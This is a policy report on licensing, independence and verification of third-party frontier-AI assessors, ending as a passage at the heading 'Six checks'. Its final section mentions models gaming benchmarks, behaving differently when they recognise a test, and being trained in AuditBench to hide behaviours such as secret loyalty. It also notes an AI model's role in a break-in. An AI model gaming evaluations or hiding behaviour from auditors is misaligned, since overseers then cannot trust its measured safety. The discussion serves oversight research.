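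Nine days after signing the law, Governor Gavin Newsom brought some deadlines forward with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order requires the registry to open by December 1, 2027, and May 1, 2027 is the deadline for the separate criteria under SB 813. Law firms have published conflicting dates, and Mondaq gives both dates for the registry in different passages.

The order does not mention the sales ban, which still starts on January 1, 2029. For the 13 months before then, registration is voluntary, and auditors who register take on duties that their unregistered competitors do not have, so many will probably wait. Both of the new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, governor-elect Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order. Nobody can enforce the order in court. If the agency is late, the legal deadlines remain those in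 the statutes, which are January 1, 2028 for the SB 813 criteria and January 1, 2029 for the registry.

### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for AI auditors that the agency designates as expert in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. Becoming an IVO is voluntary, and developers don't have to hire one.

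According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show their qualifications, set out the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and supply documents that let the agency check their statements. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess AI risks, whether it has enough technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free of the assessed company's control. The legislature left the agency to decide how demanding each criterion should be.

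The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
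- lapses in cybersecurity.

Legislators added the last item after June. This was sensible, since a frontier assessor may hold information that rival companies and foreign governments would like to steal. Most of the list concerns honesty and orderly administration. An investigator can prove that an IVO misdescribed its staff or lost its records without resolving disputes over how to test a model.

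A weakness of the entry test is that an applicant can pass it through paperwork alone. The act does not require the agency to watch an applicant work or to give the applicant a model with a known fault to find. Elicitation is a practical skill, and a well-written method statement is poor evidence of it. The agency could still add a practical test to its criteria, and it has until May 2027 to do so.

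Losing a designation would be a milder penalty than losing a licence, because a former IVO could still test models, without the title, for anyone willing to hire it. It would have to explain the loss to customers who asked, but the penalty works only if customers care about the title. Each IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature should make changes in its funding or governance easier to notice.

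Certification bodies have had a similar arrangement for longer. A national accreditor such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service can examine them against ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. The standard covers, among other things, whether the certifier's auditors understand AI, but not whether they are skilled at drawing dangerous behaviour out of a model.

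### Licences in Europe and proposals in America

A licensing system bars anyone who fails the entry test from doing the work. The EU AI Act contains the most developed version. For certain high-risk AI systems, including some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside inspection, the developer must have a "notified body" assess the system. A national authority first reviews each candidate's competence, independence, procedures and insurance, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have a short period to object.

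If doubts arise later about a body's competence, the national authority must investigate, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's status. The Commission can also investigate and, if the member state fails to act, withdraw the status itself. The Commission's power is worth copying wherever several authorities issue licences that are valid in all their jurisdictions. A notified body can sell services across the EU, so without the Commission's check the most lenient authority would in effect set the standard for every member state.

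The system has little to do with frontier models so far. Developers of many other high-risk systems may assess themselves, and general-purpose models come under the Commission's AI Office. Amendments in 2026 also postponed the high-risk rules, to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Notified bodies therefore have hardly any record of AI Act work that other governments could learn from.

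California may be about to move from designation to licensing. On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that his officials had drawn up with four outside experts. They proposed that the state license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that fail to maintain enough independence or technical expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the experts as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory design for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor.

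Developers would have to submit their models to independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards. The licensed organisations would turn these into test procedures, assess developers continually and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would give the state a lot of information that it doesn't get now. Assessors would also have to stay competent to keep their licences, so an honest organisation could lose its licence after its best people left. Staff turnover is a serious risk for groups with a few dozen employees whom developers would like to hire.

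The recommendations are not binding until the legislature, which returns on December 7, passes a law. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would license IVOs federally. Virginia's HB 797 combines licensing with a study, a reasonable course for a state with few frontier developers.

### Testing by the government itself

The most interventionist option is for the government to replace private assessors and do the testing itself. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a federal version that began on June 2, 2026. The order gave several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers take part voluntarily. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight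 to a Food and Drug Administration for AI, but the final order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence or permit for models. This provision would not stop Congress or a state from licensing assessors.

A government tester has no client to please, and its staff can work with secrets that no private firm should hold, such as unpublished software flaws or details of weapons. These are strong advantages when testing for hacking and biological weapons risks. But a hospital or an insurer can't use a classified result, and the American scheme covers only one kind of danger. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world in AI also has a reason to be lenient with them. Outsiders can complain to a regulator about a private assessor, but a lenient government tester answers mainly to the politicians who want it to be lenient.

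### What "covered AI audit" leaves out

AB 1405's ban applies only if the audit examines "internal controls, processes, or systems" and these are "necessary for compliance with state law". An assessor can probably sell tests of the model itself, or reviews of controls that the law doesn't require, without registering.

Applied to services that assessors already sell, the definition gives these results. No court has ruled on any of them.

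| Service | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under California law | Probably | State law requires the developer to follow it |
| Test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Probably not | Examines the model, and no state law requires a particular result |
| Certificate for an AI management system | Unclear | Examines procedures, but state law may not require them |
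| Review by embedded assessors of a developer's own tests for deception | Depends | Covered if the developer needs those tests to comply with its published framework |
| Annual audit under the Illinois act | Probably not | "State law" most naturally means California's |
| Seal stating that a chatbot is safe for families | Probably not, unless it vouches for legal compliance | The seller can describe its purpose as general reassurance |

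The last row shows how easily a seller could avoid the ban. The definition depends on why the seller conducts the audit, so two firms could do identical work and only the one whose contract mentions a California statute would have to register. An agency investigating an unregistered seller should collect its advertisements and sales emails as well as the contract, because a seller that promised customers legal compliance will struggle to argue that its audit had nothing to do with the law.

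Legislators' drafts covered different kinds of audits. An early draft of AB 1405, which LegiPlex reproduces, covered only audits that a state statute required. In June, SB 813 would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which a new state commission would write for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. A later draft covered audits of whether an AI system itself met minimum safety requirements under state law. The enacted version dropped the advanced standard and covers audits of the controls around a system instead of the system's safety, so it no longer includes model testing.

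SB 813 allows groups that only test models into the system, because an IVO does not have to conduct audits of compliance with state law to register. Mondaq describes IVO status as a tier on top of registration, and the agency will probably treat it that way, although SB 813 also defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. The agency's criteria should resolve this contradiction. Either way, these groups can choose whether to accept oversight.

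The gap could also mislead customers. A registered auditor must display its registration number on advertisements for covered audits, but the act does not stop it from displaying the number on advertisements for other services. A firm could register for compliance work and then advertise a model test with the same number, which customers might take as a sign of state approval.

Covering every assessment of an AI system would close the gap but go too far, because some of the best-known audits came from people nobody had hired. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites two: ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, and the Twitter users who noticed in 2020 that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces. Requiring them to register would have protected the companies they criticised. A better definition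 would cover anyone who takes money or privileged access to assess an AI system's safety and expects others to rely on the result. That would include METR and Transluce, which refuse fees but accept privileged access, and leave out journalists and most academics.

The legislature would have to make that change, because the agency can write regulations but can't rewrite the definition. If California adopts the November recommendations, part of the gap may close without an amendment, since developers' testing procedures would then be necessary for compliance with state law.

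The ban may also be too broad. It applies to any person who conducts a covered audit. Read literally, that includes a developer's own internal auditors, who could never meet the independence rule. The legislature almost certainly did not mean to stop companies from checking themselves, and a short regulation in early 2027 would clarify this.

### Whether assessors should need a licence

One argument for requiring a licence is that buyers cannot judge the quality of assessments, and a registry that admits everybody will list careless sellers beside careful ones. Licensing lets the regulator screen sellers before they do any harm. It also gives the regulator a serious threat, because an assessor who loses the licence must stop work.

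Careful sellers benefit as well. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a firm that audits technology companies, calls for rules for auditors under the White House accord, partly to protect those who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who don't. He has an interest in the outcome, since established audit firms would get a licence more easily than newcomers. But the problem he describes is real, because a thorough test costs more than a hasty one and customers need a reason to pay the difference.

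The most immediate objection to licensing is the shortage of skilled people. A licence would add paperwork for testing groups that are already stretched, and might shut some of them out. Developers facing compulsory tests would then wait longer for them or press for shorter ones. Another of the November proposals, a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, would also make each audit more expensive. The specialist endorsements suggested by Brundage and colleagues would help, because a group that knows only biology could get a licence for biology.

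The licensing authority would also need skilled people, recruited from the same small pool. Virginia's licensing of home care companies shows what can happen when a licensing office lacks staff. According to WTVR's *Virginia is allowing 'ill-prepared' home care businesses to operate with 'weak' oversight*, the legislature's research staff found that the office was refusing nobody, not even applicants who failed their on-site inspection. Ninety percent of providers were overdue for the inspection the state is supposed to carry out every two years, and inspectors usually read documents without visiting clients. The researchers blamed vacant posts, weak enforcement powers and a law that gave the office no explicit guidance on when to refuse a license.

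California's AB 1405 gives no grounds for refusing an applicant, and SB 813 leaves the agency to devise its own. Lax licensing may be worse than none, because customers would reasonably assume that someone had vetted the assessor. Any licensing bill should therefore state when the authority must refuse an applicant and give the authority enough staff to do so.

The criteria for approving assessors could favor incumbents, but this risk can be managed. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional audit standards where practicable, which suits accounting firms and certification bodies better than newer groups that test models. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies, so those companies will help set the standards for their own auditors. However, the groups must also include AI safety experts, and the act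 expressly counts nonprofits and academic institutions as AI auditors. The agency can further limit the incumbents' advantage by accepting past work as evidence of skill alongside formal credentials, since finding serious faults in frontier models is better evidence than a certificate.

People may also read too much into official status. Newsom's order describes the scheme as "certifying" verification organisations, and buyers may well assume that the state has certified the AI. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement of the auditor, and that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. But the law requires the registration number in advertisements, and few customers will visit the agency's website to see the disclaimer. Although sellers would dislike it, the agency should require a short, accurate statement beside the number, such as "Registered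 with the State of California, which has not tested this auditor's competence".

The hardest objection is that experts don't agree on how to test frontier models, so an examiner can't grade candidates who want to assess them. If the authority chooses today's methods anyway, licensed assessors may keep using them after the models have changed. California's legislature made this worse by removing from SB 813 the state commission that, in the June version, would have written standards for AI systems. Under the enacted law, the state will certify people's expertise in measuring safety without having settled what counts as safe. The November panel recognised the problem and proposed that the state set baseline standards for licensed organisations to apply.

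That objection is strong against a general licence to judge AI safety but much weaker against a narrow one. An authority can already check whether an assessor is independent of the developer, keeps complete records, protects confidential material, describes its tests truthfully and finds a fault that someone has deliberately planted in a model. A first licence could cover only those points, apply only to tests required by law, and expire after two years. Assessors hired voluntarily would register instead. If an authority later learned that a licensed method missed dangerous abilities, it could withdraw approval of the method without accusing the assessor of wrongdoing.

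## Choosing and paying the assessor so that it can report bad news

A licence can keep incompetent assessors out of the market, but a competent one may still soften a finding because it knows the developer will decide whether to hire it again. Much of an assessment depends on judgment, such as whether a weakness is material, whether a few days of testing can support a conclusion, and which finding should open the summary. An assessor can favour the developer on each of these without writing anything it believes to be false.

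### Pressure without a bribe

The most familiar pressure on assessors is the need for repeat business. Assessors that depend on fees lose income when a client leaves, and the client doesn't have to explain why it chose another assessor.

Nonprofit assessors that refuse fees still depend on AI companies for access. In October 2026 Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that assessors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. His remark matters because METR is funded by donations and is about as well protected from financial pressure as an assessor can be.

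Transluce will face this pressure at OpenAI this winter. The two intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the next assessment. Its promise to publish OpenAI's refusals gives it some protection, because a sudden loss of access would be hard to hide.

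Developers also supply computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. (The model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, which raises a separate question about the evidence.) The credits were worth just over half a percent of what donors committed to METR in six months of 2026, so they are unlikely to have made METR more favorable to OpenAI. A group with a tenth of METR's money would be in a weaker position, because the developer can limit the credits it gives.

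The prospect of a job with the developer may also discourage assessors from reporting bad news. Developers recruit from the same small pool of experts as assessors do, and embedded staff may be working beside their future colleagues. An assessor's owners can face a similar temptation if the developer might buy their company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but owners who have had one such offer can reasonably hope for another.

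### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on these pressures comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone et al., 2013). Gujarat required certain factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report the readings to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers mostly do.

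The researchers worked with the regulator for two years, on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half in the ordinary system as a control group. For the other half they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors, so no money passed from the factory to its examiner.
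- The fee was fixed in advance, at a level that covered the cost of taking the measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards (a back-check), and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

The team also repeated readings in the control group, so it could measure how often the ordinary system produced a false pass. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings clustered just under the limit, as would be expected if they were inventing plausible passes. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant.

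Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at once. They reported more truthfully about factories in the reformed group but kept passing factories in the ordinary one. The groups differed in who picked the auditor, who paid and whether anyone would check the auditor's work. This finding is especially useful for designing a licensing scheme, because a test of character or skill would have given the same auditor the same result in both groups.

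In a later survey, pollution at factories in the reformed group was lower by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between factories). This average effect was modest, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of it. They had the most to fear from an honest reading because the regulator punished extreme violations and mostly left small ones alone.

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, so the trial can't show how well any one of them works alone. This makes it less useful to a regulator who can afford only part of the package. The state still thought the results good enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

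### Bond ratings and car inspections

Evidence from two other markets helps to separate the effect of who pays the assessor from the effect of who chooses it. Bond rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors and later began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years they rated the same bonds under different arrangements. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared their ratings on 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase came among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where leniency was worth most to the agency or the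 issuer. Other things may have changed at S&P in 1974, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but without the fees it is hard to explain why the increase came among those bonds.

Vehicle inspection shows that customers' freedom to leave can make inspectors more lenient even when prices hardly vary. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State, which limited what stations could charge. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Thomas Hubbard (2002) found that California motorists were about 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

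The New York result is a reason to doubt that a growing supply of AI assessors will solve the problem. More assessors would shorten the queues and might lower prices, but if developers keep choosing their own assessors, they would also have more places to go after a bad report. Fixing the fee without assigning assessors could make this worse, because assessors who can't compete on price have more reason to compete on leniency.

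### Why AI is harder than smokestacks

The biggest difference from Gujarat is the small number of clients. An auditor who lost one factory there could look for work at hundreds of others. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, and few others have comparable models. An assessor that offends one of the six may lose a sixth of its market and the chance to learn from working inside that company.

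Random assignment also works less well with so few participants. Suppose four assessors are qualified and a state draws one for each developer every year. Each developer then has a one in four chance of getting the same assessor the next year, and within a few years will probably have worked with most of them. The state could leave last year's assessor out of the draw, but specialisation narrows the choice further. If only two groups can test well for biological weapons risk, that rule would leave only one to choose.

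Auditing a factory is also simpler than assessing an AI model. Anyone with the right probe can measure a factory's smoke again the next week, but an assessor needs the developer's permission, and often its computers, to repeat a test on an internal model. Gujarat had numerical pollution limits, so everyone knew what counted as a failure. Most frontier AI assessments have no agreed pass mark, which makes it much easier to soften a conclusion without falsifying a number.

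The small market helps in one respect, because a regulator could follow a dozen AI assessments closely, from the choice of assessor to the final redactions, whereas it can't read every report on thousands of factories or millions of cars. Journalists and rival researchers also read the AI reports, so an assessor that omits an obvious problem risks public embarrassment, which few of Gujarat's auditors had to fear.

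### What embedded assessors have agreed to

The agreements that developers and assessors signed in autumn 2026 address some of these pressures. METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may then describe publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

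Assessors in Anthropic's middle tier may also publish without approval but receive less information than METR. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where Anthropic can veto publication. SecureBio's narrow reviews may need less access, but their subject is a poor reason for a veto. Anthropic could reasonably insist on removing dangerous details from work on biological weapons, but a right to redact would be enough for that.

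Under the independence criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, easily passes a test of financial dependence because it is a very large firm with many clients. However, a test of dependence alone would not cover its separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools.

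Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The access is comparable, but bank inspectors work for the government, and the bank can't make them leave. Anthropic invited METR, and no law obliges it to let METR stay.

OpenAI's terms differ between assessors and are tighter. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes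 it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The rule on conversations is the most likely to suppress bad news. Employees know which tests their managers skipped and which warnings nobody followed up, and there may be no written record of either for an assessor to find. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an employee can be mistaken and an assessor can misunderstand. A better version would give OpenAI a fixed number of days to correct an employee's account, then let Apollo publish it with the company's reply.

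A company can also control an assessment by limiting its scope. METR will set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour at OpenAI, but only within one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reported, although it will also publish findings. Goodfire's work is useful, but a relying party should treat it more like consulting than like an outside check.

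OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes disclosure periods before publication, cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures. Delaying publication gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, as is normal in computer security. The delay does harm if the model goes on sale in the meantime, so a contract should end it at the release date or after a fixed number of days, whichever comes first. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

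More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for stronger terms in a September letter, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They want assessors to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. A group that kept quiet about a problem would then risk being contradicted by another that had seen the same evidence, which would encourage honesty more than most conflict-of-interest declarations do.

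### The independence clauses in the 2026 laws

Contracts last only as long as both sides want them. The statutes set minimum requirements, but all of them let the developer choose its assessor.

California's AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters, has the most detailed independence clause. A registered auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control or system that it materially helped to design or operate for the company. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. The auditor also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the matter under audit while working for that company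 in the previous 12 months.

The restriction on jobs ends with the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that ban, possibly because California law generally disfavors rules that limit where people may work. An auditor can therefore apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit is over, provided that nobody discussed the job before then. The agency can adopt further standards on independence, so it could try a milder rule that restricts the audit firm instead of the employee. For example, US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year after a member of its audit team becomes the company's chief executive or takes certain other senior posts.

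AB 1405 doesn't mention fees that depend on the result. Its general clause probably forbids them, since they so obviously impair objectivity, but the agency should say so in a regulation. The accountancy profession's own code, which licensed accountants may follow instead, already bans such fees in this kind of work. It is less clear whether AB 1405 covers takeover talks like those reported between OpenAI and Goodfire. Its job ban covers individuals, so the agency would have to argue that the talks are a "business interest".

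SB 813, in the version that CalMatters reproduces, lets an IVO accept reasonable market rates from the party it assesses but bars terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results. The IVO must also have no operational or management dependence on that party. Read strictly, this requirement could exclude a team embedded at the developer that uses its laptops, offices and free computing, which would be perverse because such teams are the best-informed assessors in the field. The agency's criteria should distinguish equipment that an assessor uses only for that assessment from help that keeps the assessor's organisation running. IVOs should include free computing credits in the annual report in which they must disclose changes in their funding.

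Illinois's SB 315 bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment conditional on the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But the act gives no state body an explicit right to see that copy, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, so the state might never read an auditor's bad findings.

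The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, uses nearly the same clause as Illinois for the annual compliance audits it requires of large developers. Its rules for IVOs, which would assess the very largest developers, go further. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, and the Commerce Department must revoke its licence if a material change compromises that independence. At least once every six months, an IVO would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over the wording before officials see it. Those officials could challenge overbroad redactions in the public version.

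The bill would still let each developer hire its own IVO. It is also unclear who could meet the test of independence from the whole industry. METR uses developers' products free of charge, Goodfire analyses models for their developers, and Accenture sells services built on AI. A strict reading would exclude almost everyone with the necessary skills, while a loose one would add little to the ban on financial interests. The bill leaves the details to regulations and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how independent IVOs are.

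### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | What it leaves in place | Where it exists or who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that does not depend on the result | Reward for a pass | Hope of another contract | SB 813, Illinois SB 315, FRONTIER Act |
| Cooling-off period | A job as a reward for leniency | Job hopes after the period ends | AB 1405, before the audit only; OpenAI's protocols |
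| Ban on reviewing one's own work | Reluctance to criticise one's own advice | Loyalty to the client | AB 1405 |
| Rotation | Comfortable long relationships | Wish to please the next developer | Audits of listed companies |
| Pooled fund | Direct payment by the client | Developer's control of access, and perhaps of choice | Gujarat trial; Anthropic supports the idea |
| Surcharge on audit fees | None by itself | Choice, payment and access | Governor Newsom's expert panel |
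| Assignment by the state | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Developer's control of access | Gujarat trial; Newsom's panel |
| Approval by a regulator | The worst choices | Everyday pressure from the company that pays | FTC's Facebook orders |

The fee rule, the ban on self-review and the cooling-off period cost little and should apply everywhere. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but California has only partly adopted this. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop for assessors who accept worse terms. None of these measures would have changed much in Gujarat, where factories could get a false pass simply by remaining the auditor's customer.

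A team that has spent a year inside an AI developer knows which logs matter and whom to ask. Replacing the whole organisation would lose that knowledge, and few others could take over. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must change every five years, though the firm may stay. Similarly, changing the lead AI assessor every few years, and bringing in a second organisation for part of the work, would preserve more of the team's knowledge.

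A pooled fund ends direct payments from developers to assessors and can also pay for assessments that no developer would commission. A small levy could raise the money. The FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs would apply only to developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in the previous three years. A levy of 0.1% on that minimum would raise $10 million from each of them, nearly three quarters of METR's total contributions in 2024. A voluntary pool is less secure, because a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing. Whoever runs the pool must also choose the assessors, because if developers keep that choice, a lenient assessor still gets more work.

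The surcharge on audit fees that Newsom's panel proposed would instead fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service, according to CalMatters. Public computing could reduce assessors' reliance on developers' credits, mainly for analysing transcripts and testing models whose weights anyone can download. It can't replace access to a closed model, which runs only where its developer allows. If California wants the surcharge to improve assessors' independence, it should send part of the money to them through a pool.

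The panel also recommended that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Of the remedies, this is closest to what worked in Gujarat and removes the most pressure, but assessors are in short supply. In practice, the state could keep a list of approved assessors for each kind of risk and draw one after excluding the developer's last assessor and any with conflicts of interest. Where the list is too short for a draw, an official could choose and publish the reasons. The developer could object on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, but could not ask for a more lenient assessor. The law would also need to require the developer to give the chosen assessor the same access it would have given its preferred one. Otherwise, it could use the access terms to regain the influence it lost over the selection.

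Officials can also have favourites, and a government keen to attract AI companies might assign lenient assessors. Publishing each assignment and the reasons for it would help outsiders notice this. Leaving developers free to hire additional assessors would also help, because the additional findings could show that the official assessor was too lenient.

### The FTC and Facebook's privacy assessors

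A regulator that cannot assign assessors can still tighten its control over those a company picks. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued an order in 2012 settling charges that Facebook had deceived users about privacy. The order required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, but an FTC official had to approve the choice. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only on request.

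PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy controls under an FTC order and reported that they were operating effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through another company's app. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in a 2018 paper that assessments under FTC orders were much weaker than the word "audit" suggested, partly because assessors could rely on what management told them. The FTC's prior approval of the assessor had not helped, because it covered the assessor's credentials and almost nothing about the method of the assessment.

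In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, and the FTC rewrote the rules for the assessor. Under the new order:

- the assessor must base its findings on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on management's statements;
- Facebook may not misrepresent facts to the assessor;
- the FTC can approve the assessor and also remove it;
- the assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.

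Facebook still paid the assessor. But to keep the engagement, the assessor now had to satisfy the FTC as well as the company, and the FTC could end the engagement if the work was too lenient.

In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again, partly because the new assessor had found numerous gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta contested the proposal. This one case can't prove that the new terms caused the franker report, since a different firm did the work and the FTC was watching more closely. Still, the FTC obtained useful criticism from an assessor paid by the company, and an AI regulator could copy the terms into a settlement or a condition of registration without setting up a pool.

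## Checking a technical assessment

The FTC can remove Facebook's assessor for lenient work, but only if its staff can recognise lenient work. With a privacy programme, they can read the policies and sample the records. With a frontier AI model, they would have to judge a measurement that they may be unable to take themselves. A regulator in that position can still run several checks. Those that need few resources catch careless or invented results fairly well, while the more demanding ones can leave a surprising amount of doubt.

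### Why a regulator cannot simply repeat the test

An AI test is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading, partly because of access. A regulator can buy ordinary access to a released product, but assessors often test versions that nobody can buy, such as an internal model or one with its safeguards switched off. Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer decides who else may use those versions. The developer may also have changed or retired the tested version by the time the regulator asks, and a second test would then measure a different version.

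Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one test and answer it with dangerous instructions in the next. A test therefore estimates a failure rate, and two careful tests of one model will usually give slightly different estimates. Scores can also shift with minor features of the test, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that existing safety evaluations can be easy to manipulate and difficult to reproduce, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

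Test questions also become less reliable once they circulate, because a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model then scores well without behaving any better elsewhere. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. If a regulator reuses the assessor's questions, the model may already have been trained on them, but if it writes new ones, it is running a different test.

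Many dangers have no agreed test to repeat. Cotra writes that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 distinct approaches among the audit methods researchers had proposed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Existing tests also vary in quality. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) examined 445 benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, and found that only 16% used any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test.

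Two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they used different tools. Direct comparisons of assessors working on the same frontier model are scarce, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tools alone in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 unwelcome behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and had the same AI investigator look for it with 13 different sets of tools. The investigator named the behaviour in about 22% of runs with the least helpful set and 58% with the best.

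Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

Tests still provide some information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better in real use. However, the models most inclined to think about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. A regulator can put more weight on a claim that one version scores better than another on the same test than on a claim about how often a model will fail in a hospital.

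### Six checks

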